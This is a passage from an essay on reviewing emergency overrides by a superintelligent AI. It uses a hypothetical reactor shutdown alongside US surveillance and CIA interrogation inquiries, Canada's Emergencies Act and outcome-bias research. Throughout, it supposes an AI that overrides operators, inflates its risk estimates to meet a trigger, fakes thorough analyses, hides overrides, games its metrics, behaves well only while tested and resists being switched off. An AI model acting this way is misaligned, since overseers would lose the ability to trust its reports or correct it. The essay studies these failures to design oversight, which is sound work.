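The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation".

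The best-known case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, asked an al-Qaeda courier how to mix explosives. The FBI followed him to New York, where he learned that the authorities were watching him and gave up the plan. The phone records provided nothing concrete except the number of one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about and did not arrest until the following January.

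The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin. The NSA had linked his San Diego phone number to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabaab, and a court convicted him and three others of sending the group money. He had not been planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without the NSA's help, because his number had already come up in other investigations.

Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI. A milder measure would therefore have been enough.

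The board judged the 12 cases by comparing what the phone records supplied with what the FBI had obtained by other means, so it never had to estimate whether a bomb would have gone off. If the two matched, the investigation would have gone much the same way without the programme. This comparison is better at ruling out a contribution than at confirming one. If the phone records had been the first to lead the FBI to a bomber, the board would still have had to judge whether the FBI would have found him in time some other way.

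The negative finding was more persuasive because the agencies had chosen the cases themselves. If the programme had made no concrete difference in its best cases, it had probably made none in the rest. A positive finding would have been weaker evidence, since a mostly useless programme could still have a few successes.

The board accepted that intelligence work is cumulative, and that investigators can rarely name one piece of information without which a plot would have succeeded. Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, including the subway plot.

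Two members dissented. Rachel Brand thought the programme's value might not become clear until the next large plot. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the board had undervalued the "peace of mind" the programme provided and its help in setting priorities. She also feared that judging agencies years after the fact would make them less willing to act against future threats.

The burglar alarm argument works better for a charter than for a single override. People could reasonably keep a charter for 20 years without needing it, but dangers that might arise later are not evidence that a particular shutdown saved lives. An override could also fail the board's test and still be justified, for example if the operators had secretly decided to close the reactors the next day and the system could not have known.

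The majority recommended ending the programme, and in 2015 Congress replaced it with a narrower one. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes the board's review of the replacement. The narrower programme produced one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that cited its call records, only two gave the FBI information it did not already have.

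### Twenty success stories from the CIA

After the 2001 attacks, the CIA held detainees in secret prisons and subjected at least 39 of them to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques". These included waterboarding and keeping people awake for up to 180 hours. The CIA told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that the techniques were necessary to obtain "otherwise unavailable" information that "saved lives". As evidence, it cited plots it had stopped and terrorists it had caught. The legal case for the techniques depended on this claim, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that necessity might justify them, but the department did not check what the CIA told it.

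The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) draws on more than six million pages of CIA material, which a small staff reviewed between 2009 and 2012. The CIA insisted that the staff work in a building it leased. It also would not make its employees give interviews during a criminal investigation, so the staff relied on interviews that the CIA's inspector general and others had conducted. The staff could not watch videotapes of two detainees' interrogations because the CIA had destroyed the tapes in 2005.

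Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence checked 20 of the CIA's most prominent and frequent success stories about its interrogation techniques against the agency's own records. The committee found these stories "wrong in fundamental respects". In some, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee said during or after the use of the techniques. In the rest, either American intelligence already had the information from another source, or the detainee gave it before the techniques were used.

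A forum could look for similar evidence against a claim that the reactor shutdown was needed:

| What investigators find | In the American inquiries | In the reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else had already achieved the result | The FBI already knew about Zazi's accomplice | The operators had already ordered a shutdown for the next day |
| The result came before the measure | Detainees talked before the CIA used the techniques | The operators had repaired the steel before the system acted |
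| There was little danger to prevent | Officials thought some of the plots infeasible | The steel was sound |

In its reply, the CIA (2013) rejected the committee's view that the programme had produced no unique intelligence that stopped plots, led to captures or saved lives. It objected that the committee's staff had interviewed nobody and did not understand some of the ways the agency used intelligence. But it took no position on whether it could have got the same information without the interrogation techniques, which it called "unknowable". It also admitted that it had never comprehensively and independently analysed whether the techniques worked, and that it had let contractors who helped design them also help assess them.

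Roll Call's *CIA Director* (2014) reports that John Brennan, then the CIA's director, said detainees had provided useful information, but that nobody could know whether the interrogation techniques were the reason. If nobody could know, the CIA had no basis for telling officials that the information was otherwise unavailable. The point is still fair in cases that the documents do not settle. If a detainee revealed something new after the techniques were used, the order of events fits the CIA's claim, but he might have revealed it under ordinary questioning.

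The CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) corrects several mistakes in that response. The CIA had confused the order of events in the capture and questioning of two detainees, an error it had also introduced into a 2006 speech by President Bush. It had also described some information about a second shoe bomber as "unavailable to CIA", although it had appeared in an item for one of the agency's own briefings in January 2002. The CIA stood by its account of how valuable the interrogations had been, but the dates in the records had exposed mistakes in its defense.

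The vote to start the inquiry was 14 to 1, according to Chambliss, Burr and colleagues in *Minority Views of Vice Chairman Chambliss*. But Republican senators did not take part in the study, and KEYT reports that six of the committee's seven Republicans signed a dissent saying they had "no doubt" the programme had saved lives. People who trusted only one party could therefore choose the verdict they preferred.

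President Obama had banned the techniques in January 2009, before the inquiry began. The CIA adopted eight changes to how it runs covert programmes, and in 2015 Congress wrote limits on interrogation into law.

### One protest and two verdicts

In early 2022, Canadian truckers and their supporters blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings to protest COVID-19 rules. On 14 February, the cabinet used the Emergencies Act for the first time, claiming reasonable grounds to believe that there was a public order emergency. Its measures included freezing protesters' bank accounts. The cabinet ended the emergency nine days later, after police had cleared the streets of Ottawa.

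Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry whenever a government uses it. The cabinet appointed a judge, Paul Rouleau, who could compel witnesses and documents. He heard the prime minister testify in public and saw some confidential cabinet papers, but the government withheld its legal advice. His commission found in 2023 that the government was justified in using the act, as Unpublished's *Federal Court of Appeal decision on use of Emergencies Act expected Friday* (2026) notes.

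Civil liberties groups and others had meanwhile gone to court. In 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the protests had not met the act's threshold for an emergency. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) upheld his ruling. It held that the cabinet had acted unreasonably and beyond its legal authority, and had infringed the rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

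Rouleau and the courts largely agreed about what happened during the protests, but disagreed about what the act allowed. The act takes its definition of a security threat from the law that governs Canada's intelligence service, and the relevant part covers serious violence for political ends. The service did not think the protests met that definition. Rouleau accepted that the cabinet could reasonably disagree, because it had more information and a different decision to make.

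Mosley read the definition more strictly and held that economic damage from the blockades did not count as serious violence. The act also applies only when no other law can deal with the emergency, and Mosley pointed out that police had used ordinary criminal law against an armed group at a border crossing in Alberta. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the appeal judges also stressed the act's "narrowly defined terms", which Parliament had chosen because governments had abused an older emergency law.

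Rouleau wrote that reasonable people could disagree with his conclusion, and Mosley admitted that he might have sided with the cabinet if he had been there at the time.

The reactor charter could cause a similar dispute because it refers to "an accident that kills 20,000 people". Suppose engineers expect an accident to kill 3,000 people within a year and another 17,000 through cancer over the following 50 years. A reviewer who counts the cancer deaths would find that a 12% risk met the trigger, while one who counts only the early deaths would find that even a 100% risk did not. More evidence about the steel would not settle the disagreement, so the charter has to specify which deaths count.

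### Searching Iraq for weapons

The US government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming that the country had weapons of mass destruction. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 metric tons. Once the United States occupied Iraq, inspectors could search for the stockpile. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive war would have an impartial body do the search, but in Iraq the invaders did it themselves.

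Duelfer explains in *Finding the Truth* that the US defense secretary and the director of the CIA commissioned the Iraq Survey Group's search for weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, visiting suspected weapons sites, reading captured documents and questioning captured officials. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile by the end of 1991, apart from a small number of old munitions.

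Inspectors could not remove every doubt, even with control of the country. RFE/RL quotes Duelfer telling senators he could not say definitively whether weapons materials had left Iraq before the war, though he judged that no stocks remained.

People could also disagree about what the search's findings meant. Inspectors concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so supporters of the war could cite his intentions while critics cited the absence of weapons. According to PBS's *Report Shows No WMD in Iraq*, both candidates in that year's presidential election used the inspectors' report in their campaigns. A forum would face a similar argument if inspectors found that the reactors' steel was sound but that the operators had planned to stop maintaining it.

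Separate American and British inquiries examined the prewar intelligence to judge whether the agencies had good reason to believe the weapons existed.

The inspectors were hardly independent, since they worked for the Pentagon and the CIA, whose claims they were testing. Their findings were persuasive partly because they embarrassed the people who had appointed them. Suppose a superintelligence chose its own reviewers, and they would clear it 90% of the time when an override was justified and 60% of the time when it was not. A judge who starts at even odds should raise the probability that the override was justified only to 60% after a favourable verdict, but lower it to 20% after an unfavourable one. Reviewers with ties to the system could therefore produce convincing evidence against it, but only weak evidence in its favour.

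### Reviewing a far more capable party

In the United States, Snowden's disclosures led to the review of the phone records, and the Senate study grew out of an investigation into the destroyed videotapes. A superintelligence might have no employees who could leak its secrets or notice a missing file. A charter should therefore copy Canada and require an inquiry after every override, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. This would still fail if the system concealed the override.

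Investigators also relied on documents people had written at the time for their own purposes. CIA officers wrote to colleagues who needed accurate information, and some doubted in writing that the techniques worked, so the agency's files contained evidence against its public claims. A superintelligence might plan and carry out an override without writing to anyone except the forum. Copies of one system might also all give the same account, whereas CIA officers disagreed with one another.

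Access to secrets helped the reviewers because they could understand what they were given. The phone records involved complicated technology, but people at the NSA could explain how investigators had used them. Perhaps nobody could explain a superintelligence's files in the same way.

The human inquiries were also slow. The review of the phone records took about seven months, and the Senate staff needed nearly four years to get through six million pages. A superintelligence might produce more pages than that in a day. Under the reactor charter, the legislature has to decide after two weeks whether to continue the shutdown, long before such an inquiry would finish.

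A legislature could still appoint the forum's members and protect their salaries, but this would not guarantee independent judgement. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), an Administrative Law Matters commentary on the Canadian ruling, describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when courts review declarations of emergency. Judges have some reason to defer, because governments often know more about a threat than judges do. They would have a stronger reason to defer to a superintelligence, and would find it harder to tell when they were deferring too much. They might also hesitate to condemn a system that ran their hospitals and power supply.

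The concrete-difference test would remain more usable than the other conditions, because a forum can find out that the operators had already ordered a shutdown without understanding a superintelligence. But the test requires independent records for comparison. The oversight board could tell that the phone records added little because the FBI had done its own investigations. If people stopped monitoring reactors because the system did it better, a forum would have no such records.

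A charter could pay human inspectors to keep monitoring the reactors without the system's help. Their files would show what people knew before the override and what they planned to do about it. But the inspectors would miss any danger that only the system could detect, and in those cases the test could mislead the forum. The American inquiries gave agencies credit for having information that nobody else had, because it could have changed the outcome, but a superintelligence that invented a danger would also be the only source of information about it.

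## Reaching a verdict on an override

Once the forum has its evidence, it has to decide whether the system acted rightly. It could judge the override by its outcome or by the process behind it, meaning how the system gathered evidence, estimated the risk and chose what to do. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the override, which is the outcome that matters most. But the forum will know that 300 people died in the outages, and it may learn whether the steel was cracked. Either fact could sway the verdict more than it should.

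### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same effect in a replication with 692 people.

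Another of their experiments is closer to an override, because people learned what would have happened under the rejected option. A man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won. The shutdown is also the safe option, and inspecting the steel reveals part of what would have happened without it. A forum would probably think better of the shutdown after inspectors found cracks, even if it had already accepted that the chance of cracks was 30%.

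Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision, as Baron and Hershey accept, when the judge does not know everything the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. A forum reviewing a superintelligence is in that position. Suppose it can't tell whether the chance of cracked steel was 30%, as the system claimed, or only 1%, and considers both equally likely. Finding cracks should raise the probability that the system's figure was right from 50% to about 97%, and finding sound steel should lower it to about 41%; a larger change in either case would be outcome bias.

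Baron and Hershey warn that understanding outcome bias is not enough to remove it. A forum could instead hold a provisional vote on the system's reasons before seeing the inspection results. The charter's deadlines leave four days for this vote.

### How accountability affects judgement

How well the forum's members judge will also depend on whom they have to answer to. Hall (2015) cites a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability can reduce people's biases or amplify them. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also need to be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

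The forum's members should therefore expect to explain their verdict to reviewers whose opinions they do not know. Their provisional vote should be secret, because members who vote publicly might defend that vote after the inspection instead of reconsidering it.

The charter could also require that the forum's members be drawn at random after each override, so that the system could not tailor its decision to their views. This might work less well than it does with people, because a superintelligence could study everyone in the pool, and nobody knows whether having to answer to others would make it more self-critical.

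Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments that compared judging people by their process with judging them by their results. People who expected to explain their process gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. Those who answered for results did better on some tasks that called for an overall impression rather than step-by-step analysis. In one experiment, they were also more likely to abandon a rule the researchers had given them and look for something better.

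Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantages of process accountability would carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people did not know which procedures their judges favoured, so they had to think about what a good procedure would be. Organisations usually tell their staff which procedures to follow, and a charter would set them for the system.

### Reviews that become paperwork

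Critics of process accountability expect it to turn into box-ticking. Patil and colleagues describe the worry about "cosmetic compliance": school officials, for example, might pretend to use the best teaching methods while their pupils' results stagnate. Officials who do follow the approved procedure can blame it when things go wrong, and may keep using it long after it has stopped working.

An override charter is especially open to this. It requires the system to record its forecast, the alternatives it rejected and any dissent. Faking a thorough analysis might take a human official almost as much work as doing one, but a superintelligence could decide on other grounds and produce a convincing analysis in seconds. Exam results may eventually expose a school that fakes its methods, but a year without an accident would not expose a faked risk analysis.

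The forum can make box-ticking harder by judging the quality of each entry. If the system reports that it considered closing only 10 reactors, engineers should recalculate how many deaths that would have caused and ask questions that the charter does not list. The system's answers may contradict one another if they depend on work it never did.

People who distrust AI may prefer to judge it by results. Patil and colleagues describe a field study by Tetlock and others in which managers tended to want outcome accountability for groups they distrusted. American conservatives wanted it for public school teachers, and liberals for companies' personnel managers. But judging overrides by results would help a system that deserved distrust, because its false alarms could pass for successes.

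Patil and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, but warn that people held to two standards often concentrate on one and neglect the other. A forum could judge the override by its process, and judge the system's forecasts about pumps and steel by their results. The charter could require the system to pass both tests so that it doesn't neglect either.

### A verdict on the reactor shutdown

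The forum needs two figures to judge the shutdown. One is the 5% trigger. The other is the break-even risk of 1.5%, or 300 divided by 20,000, at which the shutdown costs as many lives as it saves in expectation. The verdict then depends on where the review puts the risk, given the evidence available when the system acted:

| Risk found by the review | Expected deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Worthwhile? | Authorised? |
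|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2,400 | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 600 | 300 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 200 | 300 | No | No |

The break-even figure assumes the shutdown removed all the risk. If it removed only half, the break-even risk would be 3%. The 300 should also be the number of deaths the system had good reason to expect. If a freak cold spell had raised the toll to 900, using the higher number would be another case of outcome bias.

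The verdict is hardest at a risk of 3%, because the shutdown was worthwhile but people had agreed on a trigger of 5%. They may have wanted a margin for error, or been willing to accept some extra danger to make their own decisions. If the forum approved the shutdown anyway, the trigger would in effect fall to 1.5%. The forum should instead find that the system broke the charter, state that the shutdown was worthwhile, and leave the legislature to decide whether 5% is too high.

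The forum must also ask whether the system's 12% estimate was honest and reasonable. An estimate is honest if the system believed it, and reasonable if a careful analyst could have reached it from the same evidence. Suppose the forum settles on 3% because it has more confidence in the emergency cooling than the system did. If the earlier tests of the cooling were few and contradictory, 12% might still have been reasonable.

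The system might also have believed the risk was 3% and reported 12% to meet the trigger. Even if the review found that 12% was right, the forum should condemn the lie, because a trigger cannot restrain a system that reports whatever number allows it to act.

These findings could lead to six verdicts:

| Verdict | What the forum has found |
|---|---|
| Justified | The override was authorised and worthwhile, and the estimate was honest and reasonable |
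| Honest mistake | The risk was below the trigger, but the estimate was honest and reasonable |
| Careless | The system believed its estimate, but no careful analyst would have reached it |
| Dishonest | The system misreported what it believed, whatever the real risk |
| Open breach | The system admitted that the risk was below the trigger and acted anyway |
| Not established | The forum cannot tell whether the risk reached the trigger |

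In the reactor case, the forum heard three estimates of the risk: 12% from the system, 3% from the forum's engineers and 0.1% from the engineer who thought the marks on the scans were harmless. Suppose the forum finds no sign of dishonesty and gives these estimates a 45%, 45% and 10% chance of being right, respectively. It is then 90% sure that the shutdown was worthwhile, because both 12% and 3% are above the break-even risk. But only the system's estimate reaches the trigger, so the forum is 45% sure that the trigger was met, and the charter requires it to be more than 50% sure. Its verdict is that the shutdown was probably worthwhile but was not shown to be authorised.

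### Who has to prove what

If the forum can put a probability on its conclusion, the burden of proof matters only in a tie. If it finds a 45% chance that the risk reached the trigger, for example, the system loses whichever side has the burden, because the risk probably did not reach the trigger. If the forum cannot settle on a probability, perhaps because it can't follow the system's analysis, the burden matters more, because whichever side has it loses.

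The charter puts the burden of proof on the system because it chose to act, holds most of the evidence and could prepare its record in advance. The drawback is that the system would lose every case in which it acted on a real danger that it could not prove to people.

The burden of proof could also vary with the question. If the operators replaced the steel before inspectors arrived, the forum should not hold the missing evidence against the system. If the system left out an entry that the charter required, the forum could assume that the entry would have counted against it. Anyone who accused the system of lying would have to produce evidence, since a wrong estimate might be an honest mistake.

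The standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Excusing a false alarm might encourage another one, and condemning a justified override might deter the system from acting when people need it to. Suppose each error leads to one further mistake of the same kind, and the forum counts only lives. Shutting down the reactors when the risk is 0.1% loses 280 lives in expectation, and failing to shut them down when it is 12% loses 2,100. The forum would then do best to approve any override that had more than about a 12% chance of being justified. The same threshold applies to obeying the system, which is worthwhile if more than about 12% of its forecasts are correct.

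This is much more lenient than "more likely than not", which treats the two errors as equally harmful. The stricter standard makes sense if excusing a false alarm would do far more harm than the 280 deaths, for example by helping a system take control of the power supply. Nobody can reliably estimate that harm, so the people who write the charter have to decide how much weight to give it.

The forum could treat honest mistakes more leniently than lies, which would reduce the deterrent effect without relaxing the standard. Whether any verdict would deter a superintelligence depends on what consequences people could still impose.

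### What verdicts reward

If the system does care about approval, it may learn from how the forum tends to judge. Politicians in Fishman and Klunover's model act too often when prevention hides whether the threat was real and voters give them the benefit of the doubt. In Gailmard and Patty's model, politicians act too rarely, because voters cannot see their motives and would punish anyone who spent more on prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* groups Gailmard and Patty's paper with research on voters who expect governments to spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently.

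An example with invented numbers shows how suspicion could have this effect. Suppose a fifth of politicians are corrupt, and 90% of these spend heavily on prevention because their friends get the contracts. Only 40% of honest politicians spend heavily, and they do so when they see a real danger. A politician who spends heavily then has a 36% chance of being corrupt, compared with 4% for one who does not. Voters who care most about corruption therefore have good reason to re-elect low spenders, which gives honest politicians who want to keep their jobs good reason to spend less, even when the danger is real.

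Overrides could arouse the same suspicion, because a system that wanted power would probably use them more often than an honest one. If the forum treated every override as a sign of bad motives, an honest system that wanted the forum's approval might leave the reactors running at a 12% risk. The forum can avoid this by looking for more specific evidence of the system's motives, such as whether it gained any lasting control from the shutdown.

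Evidence from real elections suggests another way that public approval can go wrong. Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, while spending on preparedness gained it nothing. The gain came only from relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, with no measurable gain from relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. The results were similar when they counted only spending in the year before the election, which they took as evidence that shortsightedness was probably not the explanation.

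Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to individuals more than relief. After an override, people receive compensation in their bank accounts but cannot see the accident they may have avoided. A generous payment just before a public vote might win approval for a false alarm. The charter should fix the amounts and payment dates in advance, so that neither the system nor its developer can use compensation to influence a vote.

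### Confession and public ratification

In 2003 the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that officials who believe an emergency requires them to break the law should do so and publicly admit what they did and why. The public would then decide, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify their actions. If it refused, the officials could face prosecution or have to pay compensation. After the American Civil War began in 1861, for example, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without Congress's permission, then asked for and received its approval.

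Gross wants to let officials respond to extreme dangers without stretching the law to fit them. Breaking the law remains wrong unless the public excuses it. Officials have to act before they know whether the public will excuse them, which gives them a reason to hesitate.

For a superintelligence, this would matter most when the risk was 3%. The system could announce that it had closed the reactors, even though the charter did not allow it, because it expected the shutdown to prevent 300 more deaths than the outages would cause. This open breach would be better than falsely claiming that the risk was 12%. But if the public ratified several such breaches, the system might treat the votes as permission to ignore the trigger. It might also be able to predict the vote, or have nothing to lose from it, and so would not share the uncertainty that is supposed to make Gross's officials hesitate.

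A public vote would combine the factual question of whether the risk was really 3% with the question of whether a 3% risk is enough to excuse 300 deaths and a broken charter. The public has every right to decide the second question, which is about values, but a vote cannot establish what the risk was.

If all the public's information came from the system, a convincing lie would win as many votes as the truth. If voters ratified 90% of justified overrides and 88% of unjustified ones, ratification would raise the probability that an override was justified from 50% to only about 51%. The vote would not show real consent either, just as a patient has not really consented to an operation if the doctor invented the diagnosis.

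People are not helpless when someone else controls the facts. In the experimental game in *Who Do You Trust?*, citizens could pay to prevent a disaster, but only their leader knew what prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate. Some leaders benefited if citizens paid too much. Citizens noticed this incentive, trusted those leaders less and contributed less, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*

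The citizens could respond to the leader's incentive, but they still did not know the true cost. If a superintelligence gained power from an override, voters might likewise reject an honest account of a real danger. They would have more reason to believe a system that gained nothing, but would still need facts from someone else.

Ratification could therefore be meaningful if the vote came after the forum had published its own risk estimate and the operators and bereaved families had made their cases. If the forum could not decide between 3% and 12%, the ballot should give both figures. Even then, most voters would not have lost anyone in the outages, so ratification should not cancel compensation for those who had.

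### When the forum cannot tell

The forum should be able to find an override "justified", "unjustified" or "not established", because with only the first two verdicts it would sometimes have to claim knowledge it did not have. Scottish juries long had a similar third option, "not proven", which acquitted the accused. A verdict of "not established" should not acquit the system, because the charter requires the system to show that it had permission to act, but the verdict should not count as a finding of wrongdoing either. The forum should specify what it could not determine, such as how often the cooling would fail, and what evidence would have settled the question.

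One such finding is only weak evidence against a system. Suppose the forum returns "not established" for 40% of justified overrides and 60% of unjustified ones, and a judge initially considers it equally likely that all of a system's overrides are justified and that none are. After one such finding, the judge should put the probability that they are justified at 40%. After four in a row, the probability should be about 16%.

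That calculation assumes that the forum fails for a different reason each time. If the forum's engineers could not understand the system's method in any of the four cases, the later findings add almost no evidence to the first, and the system might have been right every time.

Either way, repeated findings are a reason to withdraw permission for that kind of override, because people cannot hold the system to its trigger if they can never tell whether it has been met. The legislature could agree in advance to suspend the permission after three such findings about one kind of danger, until the forum has a better way to check. Otherwise, a dishonest system would have a reason to choose overrides that nobody could assess. The drawback is that an honest system might have to leave the reactors running after a fourth warning that was correct but impossible to verify.

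## Accountability when the system cannot be punished or removed

A legislature can vote to suspend the system's permission to override people, but the vote has no effect unless the system obeys or someone can force it to. Officials can fine or dismiss a human regulator who closes 40 reactors without good reason, but a superintelligence might have no use for money and might be able to stop anyone from switching it off. Whether people could still hold it accountable depends partly on whether accountability requires sanctions, and scholars disagree about that.

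### Whether accountability requires sanctions

Bovens agrees with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom that accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Without it, he argues, an actor is merely handing over information. The sanction can be informal, such as the publicity that ruined the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism. It can also come from someone other than the forum. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, usually cannot enforce their findings, but parliament can press a minister to act on them. In *Accountability and Contracting Out by Global Adminstrative Bodies*, Ferejohn (2006) also stresses the power to penalise or reward an actor afterwards, because he doubts that direct orders are enough to control it.

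The political theorist Mark Philp holds that an actor is accountable if someone can require it to explain and justify its conduct. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), he warns against stretching the concept beyond its proper use. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, agrees with him that accountability doesn't require sanctions. In his example, an estate agent owes his client an account of what he is doing on her behalf even if she trusts him completely and has no thought of dismissing him. He can't tell her to find out for herself, and he has to explain it in terms she can understand if at all possible. The political scientist James Fearon objects that talk of accountability without sanctions confuses it with moral responsibility.

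If nobody can coerce the system, whether it is accountable under Philp's definition depends on what "require" means. The charter can give people a right to an explanation, but they may have no way to get one. Waldron would say that the system still has a duty to give one. But the client in his example can dismiss her estate agent whenever she likes. That power is part of what makes him her agent, so a superintelligence that nobody could remove would have an agent's duties without fully being an agent.

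In *Accountability*, Lindberg (2009) separates penalties for refusing to explain a decision from penalties for the decision itself, and regards only the first kind as essential. This compromise suits a charter better. An ombudsman, for example, typically can't punish an agency for a bad decision, but can take it to court for withholding information. Lindberg argues that without a penalty for silence, powerful actors disclose only as much as they like.

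On this view, the forum would not have to punish the system for a mistaken override, since punishment might deter it from making justified ones. But there has to be a consequence if the system withholds its record. The charter could end the shutdown automatically unless the forum receives the complete data within three days. The operators would then restart the reactors, if they still controlled the switches.

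### Choosing a system that wants to answer

Some political scientists think sanctions get too much attention. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, describes a "selection model", in which people choose a representative who already wants what they want and then mostly leave that person alone. The model requires a representative with the right motives and voters who have good information about those motives, for example from past conduct.

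Tight control can also make people work less well. In an experiment Mansbridge cites, psychologists paid some participants to solve puzzles and then stopped paying them. Those participants went on to solve fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. Nobody knows whether an AI system would react similarly.

The selection model seems to suit overrides. Mansbridge argues in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008) that it works efficiently when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. Under this model, accountability consists mainly of explanation. In narrative accountability, the representative gives people reasons and facts. In deliberative accountability, people can also question the representative, and either side can start the conversation.

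People could examine an AI system more closely than a candidate for parliament, because they could run many copies of it in simulated emergencies before giving it any power. But a candidate needs what Mansbridge calls a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and these tests might not establish one for a superintelligence, because it might recognise them and behave well only until it had power.

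A wrong choice would also do more damage with a superintelligence than with a legislature. Suppose people pick well-motivated candidates 95% of the time. A legislature of 100 would have about five bad members, and the rest could outvote them. If people chose one superintelligence with the same success rate, there would be a 5% chance that it was bad, and nobody could outvote it.

Mansbridge would keep elections. The published version of the 2008 paper (Mansbridge 2009) concludes that selection and sanctions are always mixed in practice. Voters who mostly trust their representative can still choose someone else at the next election. If nobody could remove a system, they would have to choose the right one the first time.

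### Three checks that depend on one ability

Explanation, debate and consequences are all parts of accountability, and strength in one can usually make up for weakness in another. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to testify to legislators, who can influence the choice of the next governor. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the general point that the three parts need not vary together.

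Rost argues that the parts of accountability would fail together if the actor were far more capable than its overseers. Sanctions look like the easiest part to preserve if the system cannot evade them, but they too depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system independently.

Even an unavoidable penalty discourages unjustified overrides only to the extent that the forum can tell them from justified ones. Suppose the forum condemns 70% of unjustified overrides and 20% of justified ones. Acting without justification then raises the system's chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points, so the penalty gives it half as much reason to avoid unjustified overrides as it would if the forum never made a mistake. If the forum can't tell the two kinds apart and condemns 45% of each, even an enormous penalty gives the system no reason to prefer justified overrides, only a reason to override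 people less often.

Rost's argument applies less to consequences that don't require a verdict. A legislature can let the system's authority expire without understanding anything about steel, but it would then treat honest and dishonest systems alike.

Rost is less pessimistic about accountability than about legitimacy, because better tools for reading an AI system's reasoning might restore some accountability. But he suspects it would be harder to keep the three parts from failing together. His analysis covers a single superintelligence, and he thinks several systems with different aims might check one another.

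### Track records and kind masters

People sometimes accept an authority they do not understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Hikers who want to get off a mountain alive may do better by following a guide than by choosing their own route. They do not have to understand the guide's reasoning, but they need an independent way to assess the guide's track record.

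A superintelligence's long record of overrides could be nearly worthless as evidence of how large the original risks were. Suppose it carries out 20 overrides, each of which removes nine-tenths of a danger, and no disaster follows. A judge initially thinks it equally likely that the original risks were all 12% or all 0.1%. The 20 safe outcomes should *lower* the judge's probability for 12% from 50% to about 44%, because each override would leave a 1.2% risk of disaster if the original risk was 12%, but only a 0.01% risk if it was 0.1%.

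Rost adds that a superintelligence might shape the measures people use to assess it. For example, if people judged it by the share of its forecasts that came true, it could make more easy forecasts. He still considers Raz's test the most promising route to legitimate AI authority in areas where people can assess outcomes for themselves.

Even an excellent and fully verified record would not answer Philip Pettit's objection that people are unfree under a power they cannot control. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution that dominates people by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost points out that there is nothing to reform in this way if the domination comes from the gap in ability between the superintelligence and humans.

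A full explanation after every override would not remove the domination either, because the system could stop explaining whenever it chose. The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet even among humans, since enough people acting together could always overpower any one person. But those people would first have to agree to act together, while a superintelligence might not need anyone's agreement.

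Pettit's objection is also a reason not to build such a system, with or without a charter. If the system could shut down the reactors whatever people decided, refusing to sign a charter would not make them any freer.

### People who answer without fear of punishment

Some powerful people explain their decisions even though others can hardly punish them. US federal judges can keep their jobs for life, and Congress can't cut their pay. Congress can remove them for serious misconduct but has done so only eight times. Judges still publish reasons for their important decisions. Mansbridge notes that the Supreme Court deliberates in secret but publishes its reasons and the facts behind them.

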